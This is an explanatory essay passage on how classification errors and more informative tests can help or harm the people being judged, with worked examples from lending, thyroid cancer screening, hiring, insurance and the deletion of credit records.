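Under moral hazard, a person can benefit from both kinds of error if a correct guess is bad for them whatever they did. Suppose a company pays a night watchman to patrol two warehouses, and every night he skips one of them to sleep. The company has one inspector and sends her to the warehouse it thinks he is skipping. If the company guesses wrong, she finds him at work and he keeps his job, whichever warehouse he skipped.

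### Loans that harm the borrower

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (Buijsman, 2023) describes a false positive in lending as "a loan you cannot afford". A loan is therefore less like the college place than it seems, since people want the college place whether or not they deserve it.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how a bank's lending decisions later affect borrowers. The bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff. In the simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays, falls by 150 if she defaults, and doesn't change if she is refused a loan. If we measure her welfare by her credit score, λ is −75 and γ is −150, so both errors leave her worse off than the correct decision would.

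On these numbers, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above 67%. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only on borrowers whose chance of repaying is above 80%. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore refuse people between 67% and 80%, who would gain from a loan on average, but it will not lend to anyone below 67%. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's expected score, the bank's profit-maximising cutoff cannot lower a group's average score.

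The harm starts when something pushes the bank to lend more. As the bank lowers its cutoff, the group's average gain rises until the last borrower approved has a two-thirds chance of repaying. After that, each new borrower lowers the average gain, and eventually the group is worse off than if the bank had lent to nobody. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the *outcome curve*.

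A fairness rule can lead a bank to lend so freely to a group that the group's average credit score falls. Liu and colleagues simulated lending with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal acceptance rates for Black and white applicants lowered the Black group's average score. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that the same rule did not lower that average. Requiring equal acceptance rates only among people who would repay did not lower it in either case.

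Their payoffs also change the ranking of the lender's rules from the earlier example. The average applicant gains 40.5 points under the income rule, 45 under the higher income bar and about 52 under the bank-records rule. The higher income bar was the worst of the three for both women who needed a car repair, but it now beats the income rule because it avoids six defaults.

A credit score is not the same as welfare, though. A borrower who defaults may still be better off for having had the money, like the woman with poor credit in the earlier example. The simulation used real credit scores but assumed the gain of 75 and the loss of 150. Liu and colleagues therefore show how γ can be negative, but not how many borrowers have a negative γ.

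Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the average value of a loan to an applicant is never below zero, because a rational person who expected to lose by borrowing would not apply. Under this assumption, γ can still be negative. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying can sensibly accept a 10% chance of losing 150 points, and still wish the bank had refused her if she defaults. But the assumption rules out people who apply because they are too optimistic about their own finances, and a lender with good data may know their chances of repaying better than they do.

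### Diagnoses that harm the patient

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that can only do harm. The test is right that the tumour is cancer, so overdiagnosis is not a false positive. The patient would have been better off with a false negative, so λ is positive. A false alarm would still hurt her, so γ is negative. Like the defendant, she is better off with the negative decision whether or not she has such a cancer.

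The best-known example is thyroid cancer in South Korea. The country started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not cover the thyroid, but clinics offered a neck ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) reported in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* that the rate of diagnosis had risen fifteenfold in two decades while the death rate had stayed the same. Welch argued in an interview for The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that the death rate would not have stayed flat if screening had been saving lives.

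The treatment harmed many patients. About two-thirds had a radical thyroidectomy and needed replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism (a shortage of the hormone that controls calcium) and 2% had vocal cord paralysis.

*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) follows the numbers through their peak and later fall.

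| Year | New thyroid cancer patients | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 322 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 331 |

About 93% of the patients had surgery. The people who could most easily afford a scan were also the most likely to have an operation. Between mid-2012 and mid-2014, 26% of the richest fifth of Koreans had thyroid screening, compared with 12% of the poorest fifth. In 2012 the richest fifth had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 people and the poorest had 85. The richest also had more surgical complications in most years.

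Deaths from thyroid cancer were most common among the poorest, but Kang and colleagues found the same pattern for lung cancer and stroke, which doctors are much less likely to overdiagnose. The pattern is therefore not strong evidence that screening protected the rich. The rich had fewer cases of lung cancer and stroke but more cases of thyroid cancer, as we would expect if many of the extra thyroid cancers were harmless.

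Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, worry that the retreat from screening went too far. They calculated death rates among diagnosed patients instead of the whole population. Thyroid cancer caused 0.76 deaths per 1,000 patients per year among people diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among people diagnosed in 2018. They suggest that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous tumours.

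Much of this increase could come from the change in who gets a diagnosis. When doctors stop finding harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so their death rate rises even if the number of deaths stays the same. Diagnoses fell by a little under half, which could raise the rate by a factor of about 1.8. The rate rose by a factor of about 3.6, so this can't be the whole explanation. Short follow-up may also have raised the rate, because people diagnosed in 2018 were followed for at most two years, and deaths from cancers that are already advanced at diagnosis tend to come early. In the first year after diagnosis, patients from 2015 to 2018 died at a rate similar to patients from 2005 to 2011. Kim and colleagues had no data on how advanced the tumours were, so they could not determine what caused the increase.

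The number of diagnoses has since risen again. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, report 35,440 new cases in 2023. They think overdiagnosis probably accounts for a substantial part of the increase since 1999, but note that national totals cannot prove it. A randomised trial of screening could prove it, but *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, reports that no such trial has shown a benefit.

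Since doctors often can't tell which tumours are harmless, a person deciding whether to have a scan has to consider harmless and dangerous tumours together. If missing a dangerous tumour is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, λ is negative when more than one in 51 of the cancers the scan finds is dangerous, and positive when fewer are. A more sensitive scan that finds mostly tiny tumours can reduce the dangerous share to below one in 51, after which each additional correct diagnosis does harm on average.

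We could remove the paradox by redefining the true class. If "positive" means a tumour that will cause trouble if untreated, the overdiagnosed patient is a false positive, and she wants accuracy as much as any other patient does. But a pathologist can check within days whether a tumour is cancer, while finding out whether it would have caused trouble means leaving it untreated for decades. Researchers can therefore easily measure accuracy only on the less useful question.

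### What fixes the signs

Changing what follows from a classification can change whether it helps or harms the person, even if the classifier stays the same. Welch told The ASCO Post that removing only half the thyroid almost eliminates the risk of hypoparathyroidism and often makes hormone tablets unnecessary. Kim and colleagues report that by 2018, more than half of Korean thyroid operations left part of the gland in place. Some hospitals offer regular scans instead of surgery, which makes a correct diagnosis of a harmless tumour much less harmful to the patient. Similarly, a defendant who fears a high-risk score because it leads to jail might welcome one that led to help finding work.

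The payoff of an error depends on the person's alternatives, because it compares one decision with the other. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that a loan's value depends on what the borrower wants it for and where else she could get the money. A mistaken refusal does her little harm if her sister would lend her the same amount, but a lot if her only alternative is a payday lender. In the second case, even a mistaken loan could help her, if she would otherwise have defaulted on a payday loan with worse terms. Liu and colleagues leave out this possibility when they treat a refusal as neutral.

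The signs can also change with the time horizon. A month after a mistaken loan, the borrower has a working car, and γ looks positive. Two years later she has defaulted and can't rent a flat, and γ looks negative. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a learning algorithm that accounts for such delayed effects, but somebody still has to decide how long to wait before measuring them. For a patient, age may determine how long that should be. A slow tumour that would cause trouble in 25 years is worth finding in a woman of 40, but a woman of 85 is probably better off if the scan misses it.

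## Why a better-informed decision can hurt the person judged

The comparisons so far treated each classifier's error rates as fixed. But a lender that gets better data also reconsiders whom to approve, and it does so in its own interest. Better data never make the lender worse off if it uses them correctly, but they can lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan even if she would have repaid it.

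### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell calls one test more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with it everything the other test makes possible, whatever the decision is and however harmful each mistake would be.

A more informative test can't hurt the decision-maker, who can always ignore the extra information. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, compares a test that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. A lender with the better test could imitate the worse one by reversing a random third of the results, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The lender has no reason to do this, because the worse test never leads to better decisions.

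Blackwell (1953) notes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that with only two true classes, the comparison comes down to the two kinds of error. On the earlier graph of error rates, a more informative test lets the lender reach every point it could reach before, and usually some closer to the perfect corner. The lender then picks the point it prefers. An applicant who wants the money regardless would prefer that the lender ignore the test and approve her, but the lender decides, and Blackwell's theorem covers only the decision-maker's payoff.

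### A lender with a cutoff

When real lenders have learned more about applicants, some applicants have gained and others have lost. The mechanism is easier to see in an invented example. Suppose a lender earns 2 on every repaid loan and loses 3 on every default. It breaks even on an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying (0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3), so it approves anyone whose chance is at least 60%.

In one group of loan applicants, 70% would repay. The lender can't tell them apart, so it approves them all. Then it buys a test that correctly identifies 80% of those who would repay and 80% of those who would default. Out of 100 applicants, 56 of the 70 who would repay pass, as do 6 of the 30 who would default. Someone who passes has a 90% chance of repaying (56/62), and someone who fails has a 37% chance (14/38). The lender now approves the 62 who pass and refuses the other 38.

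In another group, only 40% would repay, so without a test the lender refuses everyone. With the same test, an applicant who passes has a 73% chance of repaying, and the lender approves 44 out of 100 applicants.

| | 70% would repay, no test | 70% would repay, with test | 40% would repay, no test | 40% would repay, with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 62% | 0% | 44% |
| Chance of a loan for someone who would repay | 100% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
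| Chance of a loan for someone who would default | 100% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Lender's profit per 100 applicants | 50 | 94 | 0 | 28 |

The test raises accuracy and profit in both groups. It also raises everyone's chance of a loan in the 40% group, but it lowers everyone's chance in the 70% group, including that of people who are certain to repay. For an applicant who wants a loan regardless (λ = −1, γ = 1), the payoff in the 70% group drops from 0.30 to −0.08.

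Whether that drop makes applicants worse off depends, as before, on the error payoffs. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default takes away 150. With those values, and counting only the score, the average applicant in the 70% group gains 7.5 points without the test and 33 with it. So the test hurts people in this group who want the loan whether or not they can repay it, but it protects people whom a default would ruin.

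The quality of the test matters in a less obvious way. Here is the 70% group again with several different tests.

| Test is right | Acceptance rate | Chance of a loan for someone who would repay | Accuracy | Lender's profit per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100% | 100% | 70% | 50 |
| 60% of the time | 100% | 100% | 70% | 50 |
| 65% | 56% | 65% | 65% | 59.5 |
| 80% | 62% | 80% | 80% | 94 |
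| 95% | 68% | 95% | 95% | 128.5 |
| Always | 70% | 100% | 100% | 140 |

The 60% test doesn't change the lender's decisions, because even applicants who fail it have a 61% chance of repaying. Applicants who fail the 65% test have only a 56% chance of repaying, so the lender refuses all 44 of them. This is the worst test in the table for applicants who would repay. Their chance of getting a loan rises with each later improvement, and with a perfect test they all get one. For applicants who would default, the chance of getting a loan falls from 100% to 35% with the 65% test and keeps falling to zero as the test improves.

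The 65% test also makes the lender's decisions less accurate than they would be with no test. The lender uses it anyway, because a default costs it 3 and rejecting a borrower who would have repaid costs it only 2. Better information never lowers the decision-maker's expected payoff, but it can lower the accuracy of the decisions.

All this assumes that the lender draws the right conclusions from the test. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that a decision-maker who overreacts to evidence can do worse with some information than with none. Suppose the lender buys a test that is right 55% of the time and refuses everyone who fails it, although those applicants still have a 66% chance of repaying. Its profit on the 70% group falls from 50 to 36.5, and 48 out of 100 applicants are refused loans they would have received without the test.

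### Scattered estimates, same average

The test in the lender example replaced a single estimate of 0.70 for everybody in the 70% group with 0.90 for some and 0.37 for others. The same number of people would repay, so the average is still 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37 = 0.70. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread, because the estimates are more spread out around the same average. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives Blackwell's theorem in these terms. One source of information is more informative than another exactly when its estimates are a mean-preserving spread of the other's.

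If everyone starts above the cutoff, spreading out the estimates can push some people below it but can't help anyone, since they were all getting loans already. If everyone starts below the cutoff, it can only move people above it. How many people cross depends on the test. Among 100 people in the 70% group, a test could identify 26 who are certain to repay and leave the other 74 with a repayment chance just under 0.6 (44/74). The lender would then approve only those 26, although 70 of the 100 would repay.

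Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion* that the laws of probability fix only the average of the updated beliefs. Someone who chooses the test can exploit this freedom. In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, she acquits everyone. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She understands the investigation perfectly and still decides 70% of cases correctly, as before, but an innocent defendant's chance of conviction has risen from zero to 43%.

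Once a decision-maker has some information, some people are above the cutoff and others below it, and a better test moves people in both directions. Acceptance in the 70% group rose from 56% with the 65% test to 62% with the 80% test, so better information helped a group that started above the cutoff. Predicting the net effect requires an assumption about how the estimates are distributed.

### Markets that pick a few and markets that reject a few

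*Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) makes such an assumption. In its model, applicant quality within a group follows a bell curve, and an employer or landlord who gives more attention to an application estimates the applicant's quality more precisely. More attention then always moves the group's acceptance rate towards the share of applicants who really are good enough.

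For example, suppose a group's average quality is one standard deviation above the cutoff. A decision-maker who pays no attention to individuals accepts 100% of the group. The acceptance rate falls to 98% if the decision-maker's information accounts for a quarter of the variation in quality, 92% if it accounts for half, and 84% if it accounts for all of it. For a group whose average is one standard deviation below the cutoff, the corresponding rates are 0%, 2%, 8% and 16%.

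Attention takes time, so decision-makers spend it where it is most likely to change their minds, on groups close to the cutoff. Bartoš and colleagues distinguish two kinds of market, and in both, this uneven attention widens the gap between groups. In a "cherry-picking" market, such as hiring, employers reject most people and pay least attention to the groups they think worst of, even though those groups need it most. In a "lemon-dropping" market, such as renting out flats, landlords accept most people but look hardest at the groups they think worst of, and find reasons to refuse them.

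Morgan and Vardy (2009), in *Diversity in the Workplace*, reach a related conclusion about employers who find minority candidates harder to judge. Selective employers hire too few of these candidates, because an unclear good signal isn't enough to overcome a low starting estimate. Employers who take almost anyone hire too many, because they don't reject a candidate over an unclear bad signal.

Bartoš and colleagues (working paper, 2014) tested their model by sending applications from invented people and recording what the recipients read. In the Czech Republic, they answered 1,800 advertisements for flats under Czech, Vietnamese or Roma names. Some of the emails linked to the applicant's personal website, which landlords opened for 41% of minority applicants and 33% of majority applicants.

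They then applied for 274 jobs in the Czech Republic, including a link to a CV in each application. Employers opened the CVs of 63% of applicants with the Czech name and 47% of those with the Vietnamese name, as the model predicts for a selective market. The results for the Roma name don't fit that prediction. Employers opened 66% of those CVs but invited only 8% of the applicants for interview, compared with 14% of applicants with the Czech name.

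In Germany, the researchers applied for 745 jobs by email, with a link to the CV that led to a fake server error. Employers asked 31% of applicants with German names for the CV, and 19% of those with Turkish names. Mentioning 18 months of unemployment in the email had a similar effect, which suggests that employers ration attention by expected quality and not only by ethnicity.

The switch between flats and jobs is good but not conclusive evidence for the model, because the two markets differ in more than how many people they reject. Bartoš and colleagues mention that landlords may interact more with their tenants than personnel managers do with new staff, but they consider selectivity the simplest explanation.

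These results show who gets attention, while the invitations to view flats come closer to showing how information affects the applicant. When the email gave only a name, landlords invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants. When it also linked to a website, they invited 72% and 49%. Both changes are in the direction expected if one group starts well above the cutoff and the other slightly below it. But the fall for majority applicants could easily be chance, and every website described a non-smoker with a steady income, so minority applicants may have gained because the information was favorable, not simply because landlords had more of it.

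A group can also lose overall without every member losing. Bartoš and colleagues note that an excellent applicant in a lemon-dropping market might do better as a member of a group that people look down on, because landlords would then read the application closely enough to see how good it is.

### When the decision is a price

Many decision-makers set a price instead of saying yes or no. There is then no cutoff, and whether better information hurts the person judged depends on who keeps the value of the better decision.

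Sometimes the classified person keeps the gain from better information. Suppose a firm has two jobs, one suited to people who are good with numbers and one to people who are good with customers. A worker produces 10 in the right job and 4 in the wrong one, and competition makes the firm pay each worker what it expects them to produce. If the firm has to guess, average pay is 7. With a test that is right 80% of the time, it is 8.8. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness*, show that Blackwell's theorem applies directly to such workers, with pay in place of the decision-maker's payoff. It follows that if two groups are equally skilled but firms have better information about one, that group earns at least as much on average as the other at every firm. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) adds that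 every firm pays the two groups equally only when the information about both is equivalent.

In that example, information helps put people in jobs where they produce more. In insurance, it may change who pays without producing anything. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) explains how everyone can then be worse off.

Suppose one farmer's field yields a crop only in wet years and another's only in dry years. While nobody knows the weather, the two can agree to share whatever grows. If a perfect forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer whose field will fail has nothing to offer, and the other has no reason to share. Hirshleifer argues that people who dislike risk would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. A forecast that arrives after the agreement does no harm, and an earlier one may make up for the lost insurance if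 it lets the farmers plant something better suited to the weather.

The same thing happens when an insurer learns more about its customers. Suppose every customer has wealth of 100. Half have a 20% risk of losing it all and half have a 60% risk, but nobody knows who is in which half. The insurer charges each customer the loss it expects. We can measure welfare by the square root of wealth, a common way to represent people who prefer a certain 60 to an even chance of 40 or 80.

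| Insurer's test for high risk | Premium if the test shows low risk | Premium if it shows high risk | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 7.75 |
| Right 80% of the time | 28 | 52 | 7.71 |
| Always right | 20 | 60 | 7.63 |

With a shared premium, everyone ends up with wealth of 60 and utility of √60, or about 7.75. With risk-based premiums, half end up with 80 and half with 40, so average utility is about 7.63. The average premium is 40 either way, but a loss of 20 hurts more than a gain of 20 helps. A customer who doesn't know her own risk would therefore pay about 1.7 to keep the insurer from learning it.

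This is another mean-preserving spread, this time of risks, but its effects differ from those in lending. A better test for loans could help or hurt people, depending on which side of the cutoff they started on, and a perfect one did no harm to people who would repay. Here every improvement in the test makes customers worse off ex ante, and the perfect test is the worst of all, although people with a 20% risk benefit once the results are known.

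Insurers are getting more data of this kind. Herzog (2025), in *Will big data lift the veil of ignorance?*, imagines a health insurer that sets a patient's share of a dental bill based on a score for how well she looks after her teeth. Herzog also notes that many car insurers already use data that customers share automatically.

The loss in the example is small enough that a little prevention would outweigh it. If the people with a 60% risk could use the test result to lower that risk to 57% at no cost, average welfare would be slightly higher than with the shared premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study the same trade-off for people who may be liable for accidents, and find that information can have a negative overall value to society. It helps these people reduce the expected cost of accidents but exposes them to risk-based premiums.

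### When low-risk customers leave

The usual objection to shared premiums is that customers may know their own risk even if the insurer doesn't. Someone with a 20% risk who buys insurance at 40 has welfare of 7.75. Without insurance, she has an 80% chance of keeping 100, which is worth 0.8 × √100 = 8, so she leaves. Only people with a 60% risk remain, and the insurer has to charge them 60. Average welfare is then (8 + 6.32)/2 = 7.16, below the 7.63 expected with risk-based premiums. In this example, stopping the insurer from using the test lowers average welfare unless the law also stops customers from leaving or they don't know their own risk.

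In *How Knowing More Can Make Us Worse Off*, Friedman raises the problem economists call adverse selection against a proposal to stop insurers from using genetic tests. Customers who had tested themselves would still act on the results, and even a country that forced them to disclose their tests couldn't stop them from getting tested abroad. Friedman's conclusion is bleaker than the usual defence of risk-based premiums, because if neither the ban nor forced disclosure works, the invention of the test may itself make it impossible to insure against being born with a bad heart.

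Adverse selection is a serious problem in practice, but the risk of a higher premium can do more harm. Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, simulated a health insurance market that unravelled completely because of adverse selection, even when insurers could set prices by age. When insurers could also use some information about health, the resulting risk of a higher premium reduced welfare five times as much as adverse selection did when they couldn't. In the two-risk example, adverse selection does more harm, partly because customers who leave have no cover and could lose everything.

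People can also insure against a bad test result. Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024) describes a policy that people buy before they take a genetic test and that pays out if the result is bad. In the example, each customer would pay 20 for a policy that pays 40 if she turns out to have the 60% risk. After also buying risk-based insurance, everyone has 60 left, exactly as with the shared premium, even if the insurer knows each customer's risk. But as with Hirshleifer's farmers, everyone has to sign before the risks are known. A customer whose father and brother both had heart attacks at 40 already knows something about her risk, and so does any insurer that asks about her family.

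## Who gained and lost when lenders knew more or less

In theory, better information can leave a borrower better or worse off, depending on how lenders rated her before and who keeps the savings. Economists have used real credit records to study the effects of both more and less information. Some have replaced a standard prediction model with a better one to see whose estimated risk falls. Others have followed borrowers after a law erased true information about them.

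### A better model for American mortgages

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares two models for predicting default on US mortgages. The standard logit model adds up a separate effect for each characteristic, such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. The newer random forest combines 500 decision trees and can pick up interactions between characteristics. For example, a low income might matter only when the borrower's credit score is also low. Neither model used the borrower's race.

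In their 2018 draft, Fuster and colleagues used 9.37 million mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. Only 0.74% of the borrowers fell 90 days behind within three years. Plain accuracy is useless here, because predicting that nobody would default would be right 99.26% of the time. They instead used measures such as the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing scores 50%, the logit scored 85.7% and the random forest scored 86.3%.

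That is a small improvement, but it split borrowers by race. About 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers looked safer under the random forest than under the logit, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the researchers' article for VoxEU. (More than half of all borrowers can look safer without the average risk falling, because the increases were larger than the decreases.)

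Most of the improvement came from the random forest's flexibility. The random forest was also slightly better than the logit at predicting people's race from their other characteristics, but that explains little of the result. When Fuster and colleagues added race to the logit, they got at most 8% of the improvement that they got from adding race and switching models together. A ban on using race can't prevent the effects of the random forest's flexibility. In the example they plot, its estimates rise more steeply where income and credit score are both low, and more Black and Hispanic borrowers are in that position.

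A lender can charge a riskier borrower more instead of refusing her. Fuster and colleagues therefore calculated which borrowers competing lenders would accept under each model, and at what interest rate. Each lender charges the lowest rate at which it breaks even on a borrower. It refuses her if no rate would let it break even, which can happen because a higher rate makes default more likely. The premium in the table is the borrower's interest rate minus the average for mortgages issued in the same quarter, in percentage points.

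| Group | Accepted, logit | Accepted, random forest | Average premium, logit | Average premium, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Half of Black borrowers look riskier under the better model, yet acceptances rise the most for Black borrowers. Those who get a mortgage pay more on average, but the extra cost is small, about $66 a year on the average loan to a Black borrower of $173,000.

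The group averages also don't show who gains or loses a mortgage altogether. Out of every 10,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers, the random forest accepts 390 whom the logit would refuse and refuses 285 whom the logit would accept. For White and Asian borrowers, the numbers are 252 and 170. The newly accepted Black and Hispanic borrowers are risky and pay a premium of one percentage point, which raises their group's average. Among borrowers whom both models accept, the average premium rises slightly for Black and Hispanic borrowers, from −0.04 to −0.03, and falls for White and Asian borrowers, from −0.10 to −0.12, so the gap still widens.

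Rates also vary more within each group, as we'd expect when a better model spreads out the estimates. The standard deviation of rates rises from 0.37 to 0.46 points for Black borrowers and from 0.30 to 0.36 for White non-Hispanic borrowers. Before she knows her rate, a borrower who dislikes uncertainty loses something from this wider spread, as did the insurance customers who didn't know their own risk.

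No lender switched models in this study. The data cover only people who had obtained a mortgage, so they leave out those whom lenders had turned away, who may have had the most to gain from a better model. Over 90% of the loans ended up with Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored firms that insure investors against default and set much of the lending criteria. The simulated lenders instead bear their own losses and set their own terms, so the results suggest what better prediction could do in a freer market than the real one.

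### A better credit score

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, got a more encouraging result. They used Experian credit reports for a million American households from 2004 to 2015 to build a machine-learning model that predicts whether someone will fall 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The model uses information that the law allows in a credit score. They ranked people by predicted risk and compared the ranking with that of a widely used commercial score.

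The new model's AUC averaged about 91%, compared with 85% for the commercial score. Albanesi and Vamossy estimate that the commercial score puts 41% of people in the wrong risk category. Mistakes are most common near the middle and bottom of the range, where a category often decides whether somebody can borrow at all. Of the people it labels "subprime", 22% default about as often as the safer "near prime" group and would benefit from a correct label, while 15% default about as often as the riskier "deep subprime" group and would be hurt by one.

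Young and low-income borrowers moved up in the new ranking, and in most cases minority borrowers did too. The gains were clearest for those who did not later default, the people a lender using the old score was most likely to refuse by mistake.

The reason seems to be what the commercial score rewards. The length of a person's credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in commercial scores but 8% of the variation in the new model's rankings, and a 23-year-old can't have a long history, however reliably she pays her bills. Recent applications for credit and the mix of loan types each account for 10% in the commercial score and 5% in the new model. The new model puts more weight on how much people owe.

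But in a ranking, if the young and the poor move up on average, older and richer people must move down. Albanesi and Vamossy measured only people's standing, not who would get a loan or at what rate. Their data include people's zip codes but not their race, so they can't observe directly whether an area's minority residents were the ones who gained.

### How both findings can hold

Albanesi and Vamossy replaced a commercial score that heavily penalizes short credit histories, whereas Fuster and colleagues replaced a model they had fitted themselves to mortgage defaults, in which the credit score was only one of many inputs.

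Suppose a young woman has a 10% chance of defaulting. Her credit score implies 20% because her credit history is short. A logit model that also includes her income and down payment predicts 8%, and a machine-learning model correctly predicts 10%. Switching to the machine-learning model helps her if her lender had been using the score and hurts her if it had been using the logit, so she would count as a winner in one study and a loser in the other.

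The borrowers also differ. Fuster and colleagues studied people who had recently passed a mortgage lender's checks, and even Black borrowers, the group with the lowest scores, had an average credit score of 735. The average in Albanesi and Vamossy's data was 679, and 18% of people fell seriously behind within two years. Their model improves most on the commercial score for people with poor records, such as few past loans or an old default. New mortgage borrowers probably include fewer such people.

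Finally, the studies define winning differently. Fuster and colleagues count borrowers as winners if their predicted risk falls, and more than half of all borrowers won in that sense. Albanesi and Vamossy would count a borrower as a loser if her predicted risk fell slightly while most other people's fell a lot, because she would have moved down the ranking.

Researchers still disagree about how much a better model can do with poor data. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that widely used credit scores are noisier predictors of default for groups that lenders have historically under-served, and that this contributes substantially to unequal access to credit. Albanesi and Vamossy also found that scores do worse for such groups, but they present their own model as evidence that machine learning can overcome much of the problem. Both could be partly right, because better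 weights can fix the noise that comes from a badly designed score, but no model can recover payments that nobody recorded.

I have more confidence in the prediction that a better model helps some people and hurts others in every group than in either study's account of which group does better, because the answer to that depends heavily on what the lender was using before.

### Erasing bankruptcies in the United States

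Some laws reduce what lenders know about borrowers. American credit bureaus must remove the record of a bankruptcy, known as a flag, after seven or ten years, depending on the type. The record may still help to predict default at that point, so removing it makes some former bankrupts look safer than they are.

In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) used records from the credit bureau TransUnion to study how car loans changed when bankruptcy flags were removed from borrowers' credit reports. Credit scores rose by 17 points, interest rates on new loans fell by 0.226 percentage points, and borrowing rose by $18. On a $15,000 car loan, the lower rate saves about $34 a year.

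They then put these figures into a model of the market to estimate the effect on everyone. Removing flags gives former bankrupts about $19 million a year but reduces total surplus by about $598,000. Total surplus is what borrowers are willing to pay for loans minus what the loans cost to provide. It falls by about three cents for each dollar that former bankrupts gain.

The $19 million comes mainly from other borrowers. As with the shared insurance premium, lenders that can't tell the two groups apart charge them the same rate, so safer borrowers pay more than their own loans cost the lender.

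Very little money is wasted because most of it moves from some people to others. Suppose people with past bankruptcies would borrow $1,000,000 in total at 10%, the rate that covers the cost of lending to them. Once their bankruptcy flags are removed, they pay a lower rate and borrow more.

| Rate they pay | Amount they borrow | Their yearly gain | Yearly waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
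| 9% | $1,020,000 | $10,100 | $100 |
| 8% | $1,040,000 | $20,400 | $400 |

At 9%, they save one percentage point on the million dollars they would have borrowed anyway, which is $10,000. They also borrow another $20,000, which is worth between 9% and 10% a year to them but costs 10% to provide. The average shortfall is half a percentage point, and half a percent of $20,000 is $100. When the discount doubles, the gain roughly doubles but the waste quadruples, because there is twice as much extra borrowing and each dollar of it falls short by twice as much on average. (Safer customers who borrow less at the higher shared rate add a similar small loss.)

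Jansen and colleagues therefore see deleting bankruptcy flags as a way to help former bankrupts with little loss of efficiency, as long as it changes prices only a little. By the same logic, if flags stayed on file forever, former bankrupts would lose a lot and the market would become only slightly more efficient. Jansen and colleagues count a dollar the same whoever receives it, and leave regulators to decide whether it should count for more when it goes to a former bankrupt.

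The score, interest rate and borrowing figures are measurements, but the $19 million and the $598,000 depend on the model, especially its assumption of strong competition between lenders. Jansen and colleagues show that market power leaves the results unchanged under some conditions, though not in general. In *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025) describe lenders that withheld customer data from credit bureaus, which made it harder for rivals to target high spenders. They conclude that forcing lenders to share data increases competition. A borrower in such a market could benefit if other lenders knew more about her, because they might make her a better offer.

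### Erasing defaults in Chile

Chile deleted far more in February 2012, when a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone who was behind on less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. The law covered 2.8 million people, 21% of all adults. Banks could still see whether someone had defaulted on a bank loan, but could no longer see unpaid department-store cards, bounced checks or overdue utility bills.

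*The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2019) draws on records of every bank borrower in the country and on the deleted data. Borrowing by people with defaults rose by 46% relative to people without them. Because this figure is relative, it would also rise if people without defaults borrowed less, so it doesn't by itself show that the deletion succeeded.

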